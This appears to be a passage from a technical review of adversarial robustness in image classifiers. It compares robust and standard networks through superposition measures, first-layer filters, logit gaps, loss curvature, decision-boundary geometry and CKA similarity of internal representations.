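Dividing F by the number of neurons N gives their measure of superposition, ψ = F/N. For example, if four entries have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.28, so F is about 3.6. In a layer with two neurons, ψ is then about 1.8. If the four shares were equal, F would be 4. An entry that is hardly ever active adds almost nothing to F, so F can be much smaller than the number of entries in use.

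On 100 toy networks with 20 features and 5 neurons, F calculated from an SAE correlated at 0.94 with F calculated from the true weights. F is less reliable as an absolute number. When the penalty λ was small, it kept growing with the dictionary because the SAE split single features into several entries. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing F only between networks measured with the same SAE settings.

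They then trained networks adversarially on MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing, which are harder to classify) and on CIFAR-10. If robustness required less superposition, F should have fallen every time. Instead, the direction depended on how demanding the task was for the size of the network:

- With only two classes to tell apart, F rose to as much as twice its value in the standard network. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%.
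- In networks with one hidden layer, F fell if the layer had 8 neurons and rose if it had 512, even with ten classes.
- In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. In a version a quarter as wide, the rise in the deep layers disappeared.

According to Bereska and colleagues, a network with spare capacity ("abundance") becomes robust by adding features, while a network without it ("scarcity") does so by giving some up. The trends across tasks and widths are both statistically clear, but some results do not fit. In some cases F rose under weak adversarial training and fell below its starting point under stronger training, and some networks had fewer features with two classes than with three. The relationship with width in ResNet-18 was also measured at only four widths. The perturbation budgets ran from 0.1 to 0.3, which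 is usual for MNIST, but in the l-infinity norm even 0.1 is more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Networks trained against such large perturbations may differ from the robust CIFAR-10 networks that most other studies examine.

### Whether the measures agree

Gorton and Lewis find that adversarial training reduces superposition, while Bereska and colleagues find that it often increases it. Different settings explain part of the conflict. Gorton and Lewis's toy network is short of capacity by design, with 20 neurons for 100 features, and distinguishing ImageNet's 1,000 classes is a demanding task for a ResNet-18. Bereska and colleagues would expect the number of features to decrease in both cases, at least overall, as Gorton and Lewis report. The remaining disagreement concerns easy tasks and wide networks, which Gorton and Lewis did not test.

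F also depends on how evenly a layer uses its dictionary over a whole dataset, while the reconstruction error depends on how well a few entries can describe one image at a time. In the example with four entries and two neurons, if adversarial training evened out the shares to 0.25 each, F would rise from 3.6 to 4 and ψ from 1.8 to 2, even though the four directions and their overlaps stayed the same. A robust network could use more features across the dataset while needing fewer for each image, and then F would rise and the error would fall in the same layer. Measuring both on the same networks would show whether this happens.

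The size of the activations could also affect F. Bereska and colleagues used a fixed penalty of 0.1. If adversarial training makes a layer's activations larger, this penalty becomes weaker relative to the activations unless one rescales them first, and a weaker penalty tends to raise F.

Neither SAE measure directly captures interference, which is what the attacker exploits. In the toy networks, where interference can be calculated, the number of features only partly determines which attacks work and how well. Stevinson and colleagues' three-class examples have equal numbers of features and neurons but require different attacks, and Gorton and Lewis's robust networks withstood attacks better than their feature counts predicted. A wide network could therefore gain both features and robustness if adversarial training arranged the overlaps so that they did less harm. Testing this on a real network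 would require measuring the overlaps between feature directions, weighted by how easily a small input perturbation can activate each feature.

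## Inspection of weights, outputs and the loss surface

Besides studying toy networks, researchers have compared the weights of trained robust and standard image classifiers, the scores they give each class, and how their loss responds to small changes in an image.

### Thresholding filters in a digit classifier

Mądry and colleagues inspected a network they had adversarially trained on MNIST with an l-infinity budget of 0.3, where pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It classified 98.8% of clean test digits correctly and 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack.

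The first layer has 32 filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, here 5 by 5, that the network slides across the image, computing a weighted sum of the pixels at each position. In the robust network, only 3 of the 32 filters had non-zero weights, and each of those had just one. Such a filter multiplies every pixel by a constant α. After the bias and the ReLU, a pixel x becomes

$$\text{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$$

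Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5. A black background pixel gives an output of 0. If the attacker raises it to 0.3, the sum is −0.2 and the output is still 0. The output also stays at 0 for any pixel darker than β − ε, which is 0.2 here. Most of a digit image is background, so this removes most of the perturbation. Bright pixels are not protected in this way. Lowering a white pixel from 1 to 0.7 changes the output from 0.5 to 0.2. By comparison, the attacker could shift the output of an active filter with 25 weights of size 0.1 by 0.75.

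The weights of the second layer were also relatively sparse, and only those connected to the three working filters mattered. The output layer's biases varied widely between classes, and the pattern was similar in two robust networks trained from different random weights. Mądry and colleagues suggest that the networks had become less likely to predict classes that are easy to attack.

Thresholding defends well only against some attackers. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained separate networks of the same architecture against l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks (the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes). Single-weight filters appeared only in the l-infinity network. This is unsurprising, because an l2 budget of 2 can turn four black pixels white and an l1 budget of 10 can turn ten, so those attackers can push a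 pixel past any threshold.

The thresholds also cause gradient masking, because a dark pixel's gradient is zero whenever the ReLU outputs zero. The l-infinity network kept 61.8% accuracy under an l1 version of PGD but only 5.3% under a gradient-free attack. However, Maini and colleagues found no consistent relation between the number of these filters and the amount of masking.

### Filters in 71 public models

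Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, looked for general patterns in larger networks. They collected 71 robust models from RobustBench, covering 13 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) or ImageNet. For comparison, they trained a standard network of each architecture, or used an existing one for ImageNet. They then compared the 3-by-3 filters, of which the robust models had more than 600 million, using three measures for each layer:

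- Sparsity is the share of filters that do almost nothing. A filter counts if its largest weight is at most a hundredth of the largest weight in the layer.
- Diversity is the entropy of the filters' variance. Principal component analysis finds nine perpendicular patterns from which one can build every 3-by-3 filter, and the share of the variance that each pattern explains. The entropy, with base-10 logarithms, is 0 if one pattern explains everything and 0.954 if all nine explain equal shares. If one pattern explained 67% and the others split the rest equally, it would be 0.57.
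- Orthogonality compares filterbanks, each of which is the set of filters that produces one output channel. It is 1 minus the average overlap between pairs of filterbanks, so it is 1 if they are all perpendicular and 0 if they are all parallel.

Robust networks had less sparse, more diverse and more orthogonal filters. The differences were largest in the first layer and, for the two CIFAR datasets, in the last fifth of the network.

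The first layer is the only one that receives the perturbation before other layers have amplified it. In almost all the robust models, many first-layer filters added up the colour channels at a single position, much like the single-weight filters for MNIST. When Gavrikov and Keuper plotted the activations of one such network for a clean and an attacked photograph of a cat, some filters had removed the perturbation from the cat and others from the background.

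The deepest layers of robust and standard networks probably differ because standard training leaves some capacity unused. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, many of the deepest filters resembled simple blurs, while those of a robust network had more varied structure. Gavrikov and Keuper assume that adversarial training, as a harder task, uses filters that standard training leaves idle. If so, the gap should be smaller on harder datasets, and it was. The divergence between robust and standard filters, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.55 on CIFAR-10, 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and 0.01 on ImageNet. However, the ImageNet models were also smaller and less robust, and the survey excluded their first layers, which use larger filters.

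These results seem to conflict with the MNIST network, where 29 of 32 filters were idle, which would be a sparsity of 91%. The conflict comes partly from the definition of "sparse". In the survey, a filter is idle only if all nine of its weights are close to zero, so a filter with one large weight counts as working. In this respect the first layers of robust MNIST and CIFAR networks are alike. Gavrikov and Keuper also list first layers as outliers in their sparsity results, so the general trend describes them poorly. The number of idle filters probably depends on the images. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, so three thresholded copies keep nearly all the information, whereas thresholding a photograph removes colours and shades that the network needs.

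A survey of trained weights cannot establish which of these differences make a network robust and which are by-products. Some of the robust models also used extra training data that their standard counterparts did not, which could have affected the filters. Some evidence suggests that the filters are not sufficient for robustness. Standard ImageNet networks score very well on all three measures without being robust. Mądry and colleagues also built the thresholding filters and other changes into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled that network on every test image. The filters could still be necessary. Testing this would require preventing them from forming during adversarial training and checking whether robustness suffered.

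### Lower and closer class scores

Logits are the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) compared the logits of standard and robust ResNet-18 networks.

In the standard networks, the highest logit was usually large, and its values were spread fairly evenly around the average. In the robust networks, it was usually small, with a long tail of larger values. The logit gap (the difference between the highest and second-highest logits) was also smaller in robust networks, most often close to zero and rarely above five.

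An attacker has to close the gap to change the answer, and the perturbation needed depends on both the size of the gap and how fast it shrinks. A gap of 20 that shrinks by 40 per unit of perturbation closes after half a unit, while a gap of 5 that shrinks by 0.5 per unit closes after ten. Within a robust network, images with larger gaps were much harder to attack, but this did not reliably hold in a standard network.

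Standard and robust networks were also confident about different images. Seguin and colleagues ranked the test images of each class by the network's confidence. A standard and a robust network ranked an average of 11.8% of images more than half the maximum distance apart, compared with 1.1% for two robust networks. The robust networks tended to be most confident about objects on plain backgrounds.

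To find out which of these properties matter, Seguin and colleagues used distillation. They altered a robust network's logits in various ways, then trained new networks to copy the altered logits on clean images only. The original robust network had 41.5% robust accuracy under the first two attacks in AutoAttack.

| Logits that the new network copied | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
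| Unaltered | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Highest logit kept, the rest shuffled among the other classes | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with the robust network's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| The robust network's values, assigned to classes in a standard network's order | 87.9% | 0.0% |

The targets in the last row had exactly the same distribution of values as the robust network's logits, including the small gaps, but copying them produced no robustness. The benefit depended on which classes had high logits in the robust network for each image. Getting within 1% of the full benefit required copying the seven highest of the ten logits. These results make it doubtful that a simple penalty on large logits could replace adversarial training.

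### Slope and curvature of the loss

How fast an attack succeeds depends on the shape of the loss around an image. For a small perturbation δ, a second-order expansion approximates it:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss at the clean image. H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each colour value changes, with 3,072 rows and columns for CIFAR-10. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss bends along 3,072 perpendicular directions, and they are all zero if the loss is linear. This Hessian concerns changes to the input, whereas research on "flat minima" usually concerns changes to the weights.

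Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used the expansion to bound the smallest l2 perturbation that fools a two-class network. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the answer changes, and let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H. The perturbation must then have a length of at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

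Suppose c and the slope ‖g‖ are both 1. With no curvature, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 1. The bound falls to 0.5 if ν is 4, and to 0.2 if ν is 40. The bound is exact if the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature, because slope and curvature then raise the loss together. The average cosine between these two directions was 0.43 in a standard CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

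The bound depends on slope as well as curvature, so it does not contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. A perfectly linear network with a steep slope is easy to fool, and at a given slope, upward curvature makes it easier still.

To measure the effect of adversarial training, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-18 for 20 more epochs on adversarially perturbed images. They estimated the eigenvalues at 100 test images by comparing gradients at points a small distance apart, because a ReLU network consists of many linear pieces and exact second derivatives at a single point would miss most of the curvature. Before the extra training, a few eigenvalues were very large and the rest were small. Afterwards, the large ones were much smaller.

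The change also showed up as a smaller gap between the FGSM and PGD-20 attacks. At a budget of 4/255, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but 0.2% under PGD-20. After adversarial training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. FGSM relies on the slope at the clean image, so it works almost as well as PGD when that slope hardly changes.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured departures from linearity over the whole budget instead of at one point:

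$$\gamma = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \left| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - g^\top\delta \right|$$

γ is the largest error that a straight-line prediction of the loss can make. In one experiment, researchers adversarially trained several copies of a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-10, varying the number of PGD steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10 and robust accuracy was 0%. With four or more, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. The networks trained with weak attacks had a loss surface so jagged that a short attack missed the worst perturbations, another example of gradient masking.

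*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that during fast adversarial training the loss becomes locally convex within a few epochs. The remaining curvature bends upwards, so a straight-line prediction tends to underestimate how much an attack raises the loss. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions late in training, ordinary stochastic gradient descent also limits input curvature. Standard networks usually have almost no robust accuracy despite this effect, so the difference in curvature between them and robust networks is one of degree.

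### Penalizing curvature directly

Robust networks have flatter loss surfaces, but flatness could be a by-product of adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by training for low curvature without training on the loss of attacked images. They added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\|\nabla L(x+hz) - \nabla L(x)\|^2$$

Here z is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1, and h is a small distance. The penalty grows as the gradient changes more between the two points. Checking every direction would be too slow, so the penalty uses only one, in which curvature tends to be high.

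Twenty epochs of this training raised the robust accuracy of a standard ResNet-18 from 0.0% to 36.3% under PGD-20, and a wider network reached 41.4%. Mądry and colleagues had reported 43.7% and 45.8% for adversarially trained networks of roughly comparable sizes. Gradient masking does not seem to explain the gain, because the wider network still had 41.1% accuracy under 100 PGD steps and 44.5% under an attack that does not use gradients. The Hessian's eigenvalues also came to resemble those of an adversarially trained network.

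Qin and colleagues trained their own versions on a single architecture and used a stronger evaluation, which attacks towards every wrong class in turn. They also tested a penalty of their own, which adds γ and the size of the slope term gᵀδ to the loss:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 48.79% |
| Curvature penalty | 84.31% | 45.43% |
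| Local linearity penalty | 86.83% | 51.13% |

The curvature penalty provides most of the robustness of adversarial training, even under a strong attack. The linearity penalty also works better than adversarial training when computation is limited. With only two PGD steps to find the worst perturbation δ, penalizing the linearity measure γ alone gave 44.50% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gave 0%. On ImageNet at 4/255, training with the full penalty took 7 hours, compared with 36 for adversarial training, and raised robust accuracy from 39.7% to 47.0%. At 16/255, however, robust accuracy was only about 6% with either method. The penalties require extra derivatives, so Johnson and Rim describe the saving over multi-step PGD as real but partial.

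Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that reduced curvature is what makes adversarially trained networks robust. The experiment is much better evidence than a comparison of finished networks, because they changed the curvature deliberately and robustness followed. But it does not isolate curvature from slope. Qin and colleagues proved that, for the usual loss and apart from an approximation error,

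$$|g^\top\delta| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\gamma}{p}}$$

where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. Suppose that p is 0.9 and γ is 0.1. The clean loss is 0.11, the slope can add at most 0.47 and the departure from linearity at most 0.10. The total of 0.68 is just below 0.69, the loss at which the correct class has a probability of one half, so the answer cannot change. A penalty on γ thus also limits the slope, and either could be responsible for the gain. The linearity penalty is also fairly close to adversarial training, since γ includes the loss on a perturbed image.

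Curvature measures need care for another reason. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, showed that adding the same vector to every class's weights in a network's last layer leaves all predictions unchanged but can make a related measure of flatness, based on that layer, arbitrarily large. Ignoring the slope is also risky, because the average gradient over a training set can be zero while the gradients for individual examples are not. In one of Opazo's examples, a robustness guarantee that left out the slope underestimated the rise in loss by a factor of more than 210.

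Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, found that an activation function can have too little curvature as well as too much. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and fell below and above that range. They link the peak to the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, so it does not conflict with the results on curvature with respect to the inputs. They trained each setting only once, but the peak appeared across two datasets, two architectures and three forms of adversarial training.

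### The shape of the decision boundary

Rescaling all the logits changes the curvature of the loss but not the network's predictions. The decision boundary, where two classes have equal scores, also stays the same, so its shape is a cleaner measure than the loss's curvature. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured this shape for standard and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*.

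For each of 100 test images, one study searched for the nearest point on the decision boundary, then for the nearest point in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly with each new direction, even in between the directions searched. The boundary is therefore close to an image across a large region of directions in both robust and standard networks, although it is farther away in robust ones.

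They then measured the boundary's principal curvatures, which describe how sharply a surface bends in each direction. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, both near adversarial images and between pairs of ordinary test images. The flattening was greater in the directions the attack had found than in random ones, which fits the earlier result that adversarial training mainly shrinks a few large eigenvalues. This difference between directions also explains why plots of the loss along a random direction can miss much of the effect.

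The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the clean accuracy did. Within the 50 directions, robust networks also usually had a greater variety of wrong classes near an image. Paiton and colleagues used only images that the networks classified correctly, and their search may have missed closer boundary points, so the distances are upper bounds.

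## Comparisons of internal representations across networks

Two networks can have similar decision boundaries but quite different inner layers. To compare those layers, researchers give both networks the same images and compare which images each layer represents as similar. Comparing the layers neuron by neuron does not work, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary and the layers may differ in size.

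### Centered kernel alignment

The usual score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, after subtracting each neuron's average. Let Y be the same table for the other layer. Then

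$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is large if neurons in one layer vary together with neurons in the other, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. An equivalent method is to make a table for each layer of how similar it finds every pair of images, then take the cosine between the two tables.

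In a simple example, two layers respond to four images: a cat on grass, a cat on a road, a truck on grass and a truck on a road. The first layer has one neuron, which separates cats from trucks with activations of 1, 1, −1 and −1. The second layer has the same neuron and one that separates grass from road, with activations of 1, −1, 1 and −1. The CKA between the layers is 16/(4 × 5.66), or 0.71. Tripling the activations of the grass/road neuron lowers the score to 0.11, and cutting them to a third raises it to 0.99. A classifier could tell cats from trucks equally well in all three cases.

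Rotating the activations or changing their overall scale does not affect CKA, which is sensible because neither changes which images lie close together. But the example shows that the score depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. It can therefore miss a small difference that strongly affects the network's output, and adversarial perturbations may exploit such differences.

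### Similarity between the layers of one network

*Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) calculated CKA between every pair of layers in standard and robust networks. The CIFAR-10 experiments used Wide ResNets, which have more channels per layer than ordinary ResNets, and an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The experiments on ImageNette and ImageWoof, two small subsets of ImageNet, used ResNets and a budget of 4/255. All adversarial training used ten-step PGD.

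In a standard network, the layers form blocks, with representations that are very similar within a block and much less similar to those of other layers. This pattern, known as block structure, almost disappeared in robust networks, where even layers far apart had similar representations. The blocks faded gradually as the training budget rose. The result held for all three datasets, and other similarity measures gave similar results.

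Cianfarani and colleagues conclude that the layers of robust networks are less specialized. They suggest that robustness is a harder task, so a network of a given size has less capacity to spare. Consistent with this, narrowing the network had an effect similar to raising the perturbation budget. But making the robust networks eight times as wide restored only a little block structure at small budgets and almost none at large ones, and it should have restored more if a shortage of capacity were the main cause.

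The blocks may have a cause other than specialization. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced them to a small group of images that share a simple visual property and dominate the activations of every layer in the block. The dominant images can differ between networks trained from different random weights. Adversarial training might therefore remove the blocks by stopping a few images from dominating, whether or not it changes how the layers specialize. Recalculating CKA for the standard networks without their dominant images would test this.

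Similar layers are not necessarily redundant either. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that high CKA means two layers arrange the images similarly, not that one copies the other. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its output to its input, so part of the representation passes through unchanged. Standard ResNets have these connections too, so the connections alone cannot explain the difference between robust and standard networks, but the blocks in robust networks might change their input less. The similarity is compatible with Gavrikov and Keuper's finding that robust CIFAR networks have more varied filters in their deep layers, because layers with varied filters can still arrange the images similarly.

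A direct comparison of a standard network and a robust one with the same architecture showed very little similarity between their internal representations. The type of attack used in training made less difference. A network trained against l-infinity attacks and one trained against l2 attacks were almost as similar as two networks trained against the same attack. Networks trained against two visually unrelated attacks, one adding artificial snow and the other a striped texture, were also fairly similar.

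### Clean and perturbed images

CKA can also compare a layer's representations of clean images with those of the same images after an attack. In Cianfarani and colleagues' standard networks, the score was high in the early layers and fell to nearly zero by the last layers. On ImageNette and ImageWoof, up to a third of the layers were largely unaffected by the attack. This agrees with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that the first few layers of some standard networks are already fairly robust. In robust networks, the score stayed high until about the last ten layers.

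The attacks changed many of the robust CIFAR-10 network's answers, even though the high CKA scores indicate that most layers kept nearly the same overall arrangement of images. The network classified 87.6% of clean test images correctly but only 44.2% under attack. The scores do not show whether the damage occurs mainly in the last few layers or whether earlier layers contain small changes that CKA barely detects and later layers amplify.

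CKA might also help explain why attacks transfer between some networks but not others. A standard network had only 4% accuracy on images perturbed to fool a standard Wide ResNet twice as wide, whereas a standard network had 79% accuracy on images perturbed to fool a robust network of the same architecture. Cianfarani and colleagues attribute the poor transfer in the second case to the two networks' representations of the perturbed images, which diverged right after the first layer. But robust and standard networks also represent clean images differently, so a low CKA score on perturbed images does not show that the attack caused the difference.

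Cianfarani and colleagues also compared each layer with itself at different points in training. In both kinds of network, the first two of the three main blocks came close to their final representations within the first 10 of 100 epochs. The deeper layers of the robust network kept changing, with large jumps between epochs. They became less similar to both their earlier and final representations once robust loss began to rise on held-out images while still falling on training images. The researchers conclude that robust overfitting mainly affects the deeper layers.

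A freezing experiment supports part of this conclusion. Freezing the first block of a narrower network after about 20 epochs gave a best robust accuracy of 46–47%, and freezing it later brought no further gain. Freezing it after two epochs gave about 43%. The early layers therefore need little training after epoch 20. The experiment does not show that changes in the deeper layers cause the overfitting. Testing that would require restraining those layers instead.

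### Training without labels

These results do not depend on training with class labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image and different ones to different images. In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) compared contrastive learning with supervised learning and with a version of contrastive learning that uses labels to decide which images belong together. They trained networks with each method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both with and without attacks.

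With standard training, all three methods produced networks that represented clean and perturbed images very differently. With all three methods, adversarial training made these representations much more alike and also made distant layers more similar to each other. Networks whose representations of clean and perturbed images were more similar near the output tended to be more robust.

For the networks adversarially trained without labels, continuing adversarial training of the whole network with labels gave higher clean and robust accuracy than freezing the network and training only a final classifier on top. It also further increased the similarity between distant layers. Continued training made little difference for the two methods that had used labels from the start. Because it changed the labels, weights and representations together, the comparison does not show that greater similarity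 caused the improvement.

Ghofrani and colleagues go further and say that adversarial training moves representations towards a universal set, regardless of the learning method. Their comparisons of clean and perturbed images do not establish this, because two networks can each be stable under attack while representing the same images in completely different ways. Testing for universality requires comparing different networks.

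### Whether robust networks converge

*If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) compares internal representations across networks, after first addressing a flaw in the usual similarity measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA). In *a better index of similarity*, a blog post about the work, Jones imagines one network with a neuron that detects cat ears and another with a neuron that detects cat tails. Photographs that show ears usually show tails too, so the two neurons are active on mostly the same images. CKA is therefore high even though the networks rely on different features.

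To separate such features, Jones and colleagues used the image-matching procedure that Ilyas and colleagues used to build their robust dataset. Suppose they start from a photograph of a toucan and match it to one of a cat, using a network that detects only tails. The resulting image, which they call an inverted image, should show a toucan with a cat's tail but no cat's ears. The ear-detecting network would not respond to it as a cat, so the two networks would get a low score.

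For nine standard ImageNet architectures, the average CKA between pairs was 0.67 on ordinary photographs but quite low on inverted images. Most of the similarity on photographs therefore came from features that tend to occur together in them. But as networks became more robust, their similarity on inverted images rose, even between different architectures. Jones and colleagues infer that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations. If so, researchers could learn about many robust networks by studying one.

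Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed nearly the same measure in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They find pairs of images that one network represents alike and check whether a second network also represents them alike. On CIFAR-10, they compared two ResNets and two VGG networks. VGG is an older design that lacks the connections that let a ResNet layer's input bypass the layer. Adversarial training raised the scores, even between a ResNet and a VGG network. It also raised them in every layer between a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CIFAR-100. Scores between standard and robust networks were lower.

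That last result agrees with the low CKA that Cianfarani and colleagues found between standard and robust networks. Jones and colleagues, however, found that robust networks also become more similar to standard ones, but asymmetrically. Their score depends on which network produced the inverted images, whereas ordinary CKA is the same in both directions. The explanation may be that a standard network responds to a robust network's features but also uses others that the robust network ignores. This is a guess, because the studies also used different images, layers and datasets.

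### Similar mechanisms, different answers

If robust networks were universal in a strong sense, they should also assign the same classes to images. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested this for seven architectures on ImageNet, with l2 training budgets from 0 to 3, and found that average agreement on ordinary images fell as robustness rose. Agreement here is the share of images to which two networks assign the same class, whether or not that class is correct.

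Part of this fall probably comes from the lower accuracy of robust networks. Two networks with 76% accuracy must agree on at least 52% of images, because they are both correct on at least that many. At 60% accuracy, the minimum is 20%. The ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 75.8% with standard training to 62.8% at the largest budget. Klabunde and colleagues note that agreement increased relative to the range that the accuracies allow. It was still far below the maximum, so the networks had not converged on the same answers.

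Agreement between networks on inverted images rose with robustness. Adversarial training therefore seems to make networks rely on more similar features, as Jones and colleagues had proposed, even though agreement on ordinary photographs falls as robustness increases.

Klabunde and colleagues considered several possible sources of the disagreement. One was that CKA overstated the similarity of the representations, so they added three other measures. The first finds the best rotation of one representation onto the other, the second compares the ten nearest neighbours of each image, and the third compares the overall topology. On ImageNet, all of them showed that representations became more similar as robustness increased. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only the nearest-neighbour measure correlated significantly with robustness for ordinary images. For inverted images, the trend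 held on all three datasets.

The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence against convergence because many of those networks were poorly trained. The ResNet-50 trained with an l2 budget of 0.5 had 78.7% clean and 37.7% robust accuracy, whereas Ilyas and colleagues reached 90.8% and 70.9% with the same architecture, dataset and budget. The networks for the 100-class subset were much better, so the fact that they didn't follow the ImageNet trend is more informative, though they covered only four architectures.

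For the most robust ImageNet networks, averaging over all images did not seem to hide large differences on the images where two networks disagreed. Representations were slightly more similar on those images by the three measures that use the whole set of images. They were less similar by the nearest-neighbour measure, but the difference was less than one neighbour in ten.

That left the final layer, which Klabunde and colleagues replaced in the most robust networks with a new linear layer trained on clean images. The new classifiers agreed with each other more often than the original classifiers of either the robust or the standard networks did, except in pairs that included a ResNet-18. They did so despite being less accurate and less robust, which would normally reduce agreement.

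This is good evidence that robust representations allow more agreement than the original classifiers reach. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the representations become similar only late in training, which leaves the classifiers too little time to converge. But the new classifiers also differed in that they trained on clean images and on representations that no longer changed, and either difference could have made their answers more alike. Retraining them on perturbed images while keeping the other layers frozen would help separate these explanations.

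### Displacement in small digit classifiers

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) measured how far attacks move each image's representation, whereas the studies above mostly compare how networks arrange clean or inverted images. They asked whether this measure ranks networks in the same order as accuracy does. They trained 48 small fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST images. Three were standard, and the other 45 were adversarially trained, one for each combination of three one-step attacks, five attack budgets and three random starts.

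One of the attacks was FGSM. The other two keep the relative sizes of the entries in the loss gradient g, and not only their signs:

- The l2 attack moves the image by εg/‖g‖₂, so the whole perturbation has length ε.
- The l-infinity attack moves it by εg/‖g‖∞, so only the pixel with the largest gradient moves by ε.

For each image, the activations of the second-to-last layer were recorded before and after an attack, then compressed into three dimensions with M-PHATE, a method for visualizing how data changes over time. Normalized displacement is the average distance that the attack moved an image, divided by the typical distance between two clean images. Neighbour recovery is the share of attacked images whose ten nearest clean images include their own clean version.

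When Ismalej and colleagues tested each network on the attack used in its own training, those trained on the l-infinity attack lost the least accuracy. But their displacement, averaged over all three attacks, was the largest among the adversarially trained networks at the three largest budgets (0.095, 0.153 and 0.233). Their neighbour recovery was also the lowest, falling from 77% to 30%. The networks trained on FGSM did best on both geometric measures. The training methods thus seemed to rank in opposite orders on accuracy and geometry.

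The reversal comes from unequal attacks. At a budget of 8/255, the average FGSM perturbation had an l2 length of 0.67, about four times that of the l-infinity attack, at 0.16. The standard networks lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy under FGSM but only 5.5 under the l-infinity attack. A network tested only on the l-infinity attack therefore had a much easier test. The accuracy losses at the largest budget, 32/255 (2.0 for the l2 attack), make this clear:

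| Training | Loss under FGSM | Loss under the l2 attack | Loss under the l-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6 points | 80.1 points | 38.0 points |
| FGSM | 32.6 points | 47.0 points | 10.2 points |
| l2 attack | 41.2 points | 39.8 points | 13.9 points |
| l-infinity attack | 72.1 points | 66.6 points | 17.3 points |

When all networks face the same attack, the l-infinity networks do worst of the three adversarially trained groups in every column, so they rank last in accuracy as well as in the geometric comparison. They look best when each group is tested against its own attack, where they lose 17.3 points.

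Accuracy and displacement also agree when each network is tested on the attack it was trained against. At the largest budget, the l-infinity networks had a displacement of 0.133 under their own attack and the FGSM networks had 0.206 under FGSM, so displacement also favours the l-infinity networks. The rankings were opposite when accuracy on matched attacks was compared with geometry averaged over all attacks. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks differ in difficulty and suggest matching the actual size of the perturbations in future work.

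A smaller discrepancy remains under FGSM at the largest budget, where training on the l-infinity attack gave about a quarter of the accuracy benefit of training on FGSM but more than half of the reduction in displacement. This is not very surprising, because accuracy changes only when an image crosses a decision boundary. A defence can reduce displacement considerably and still leave most images on the wrong side.

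Compressing the representations to three dimensions also exaggerates the damage from attacks. For standard networks under FGSM at 16/255, neighbour recovery was 25% after compression but 87% in the original 64 dimensions. The attacks had mostly left the images near their clean versions, but the compression lost much of that local structure.

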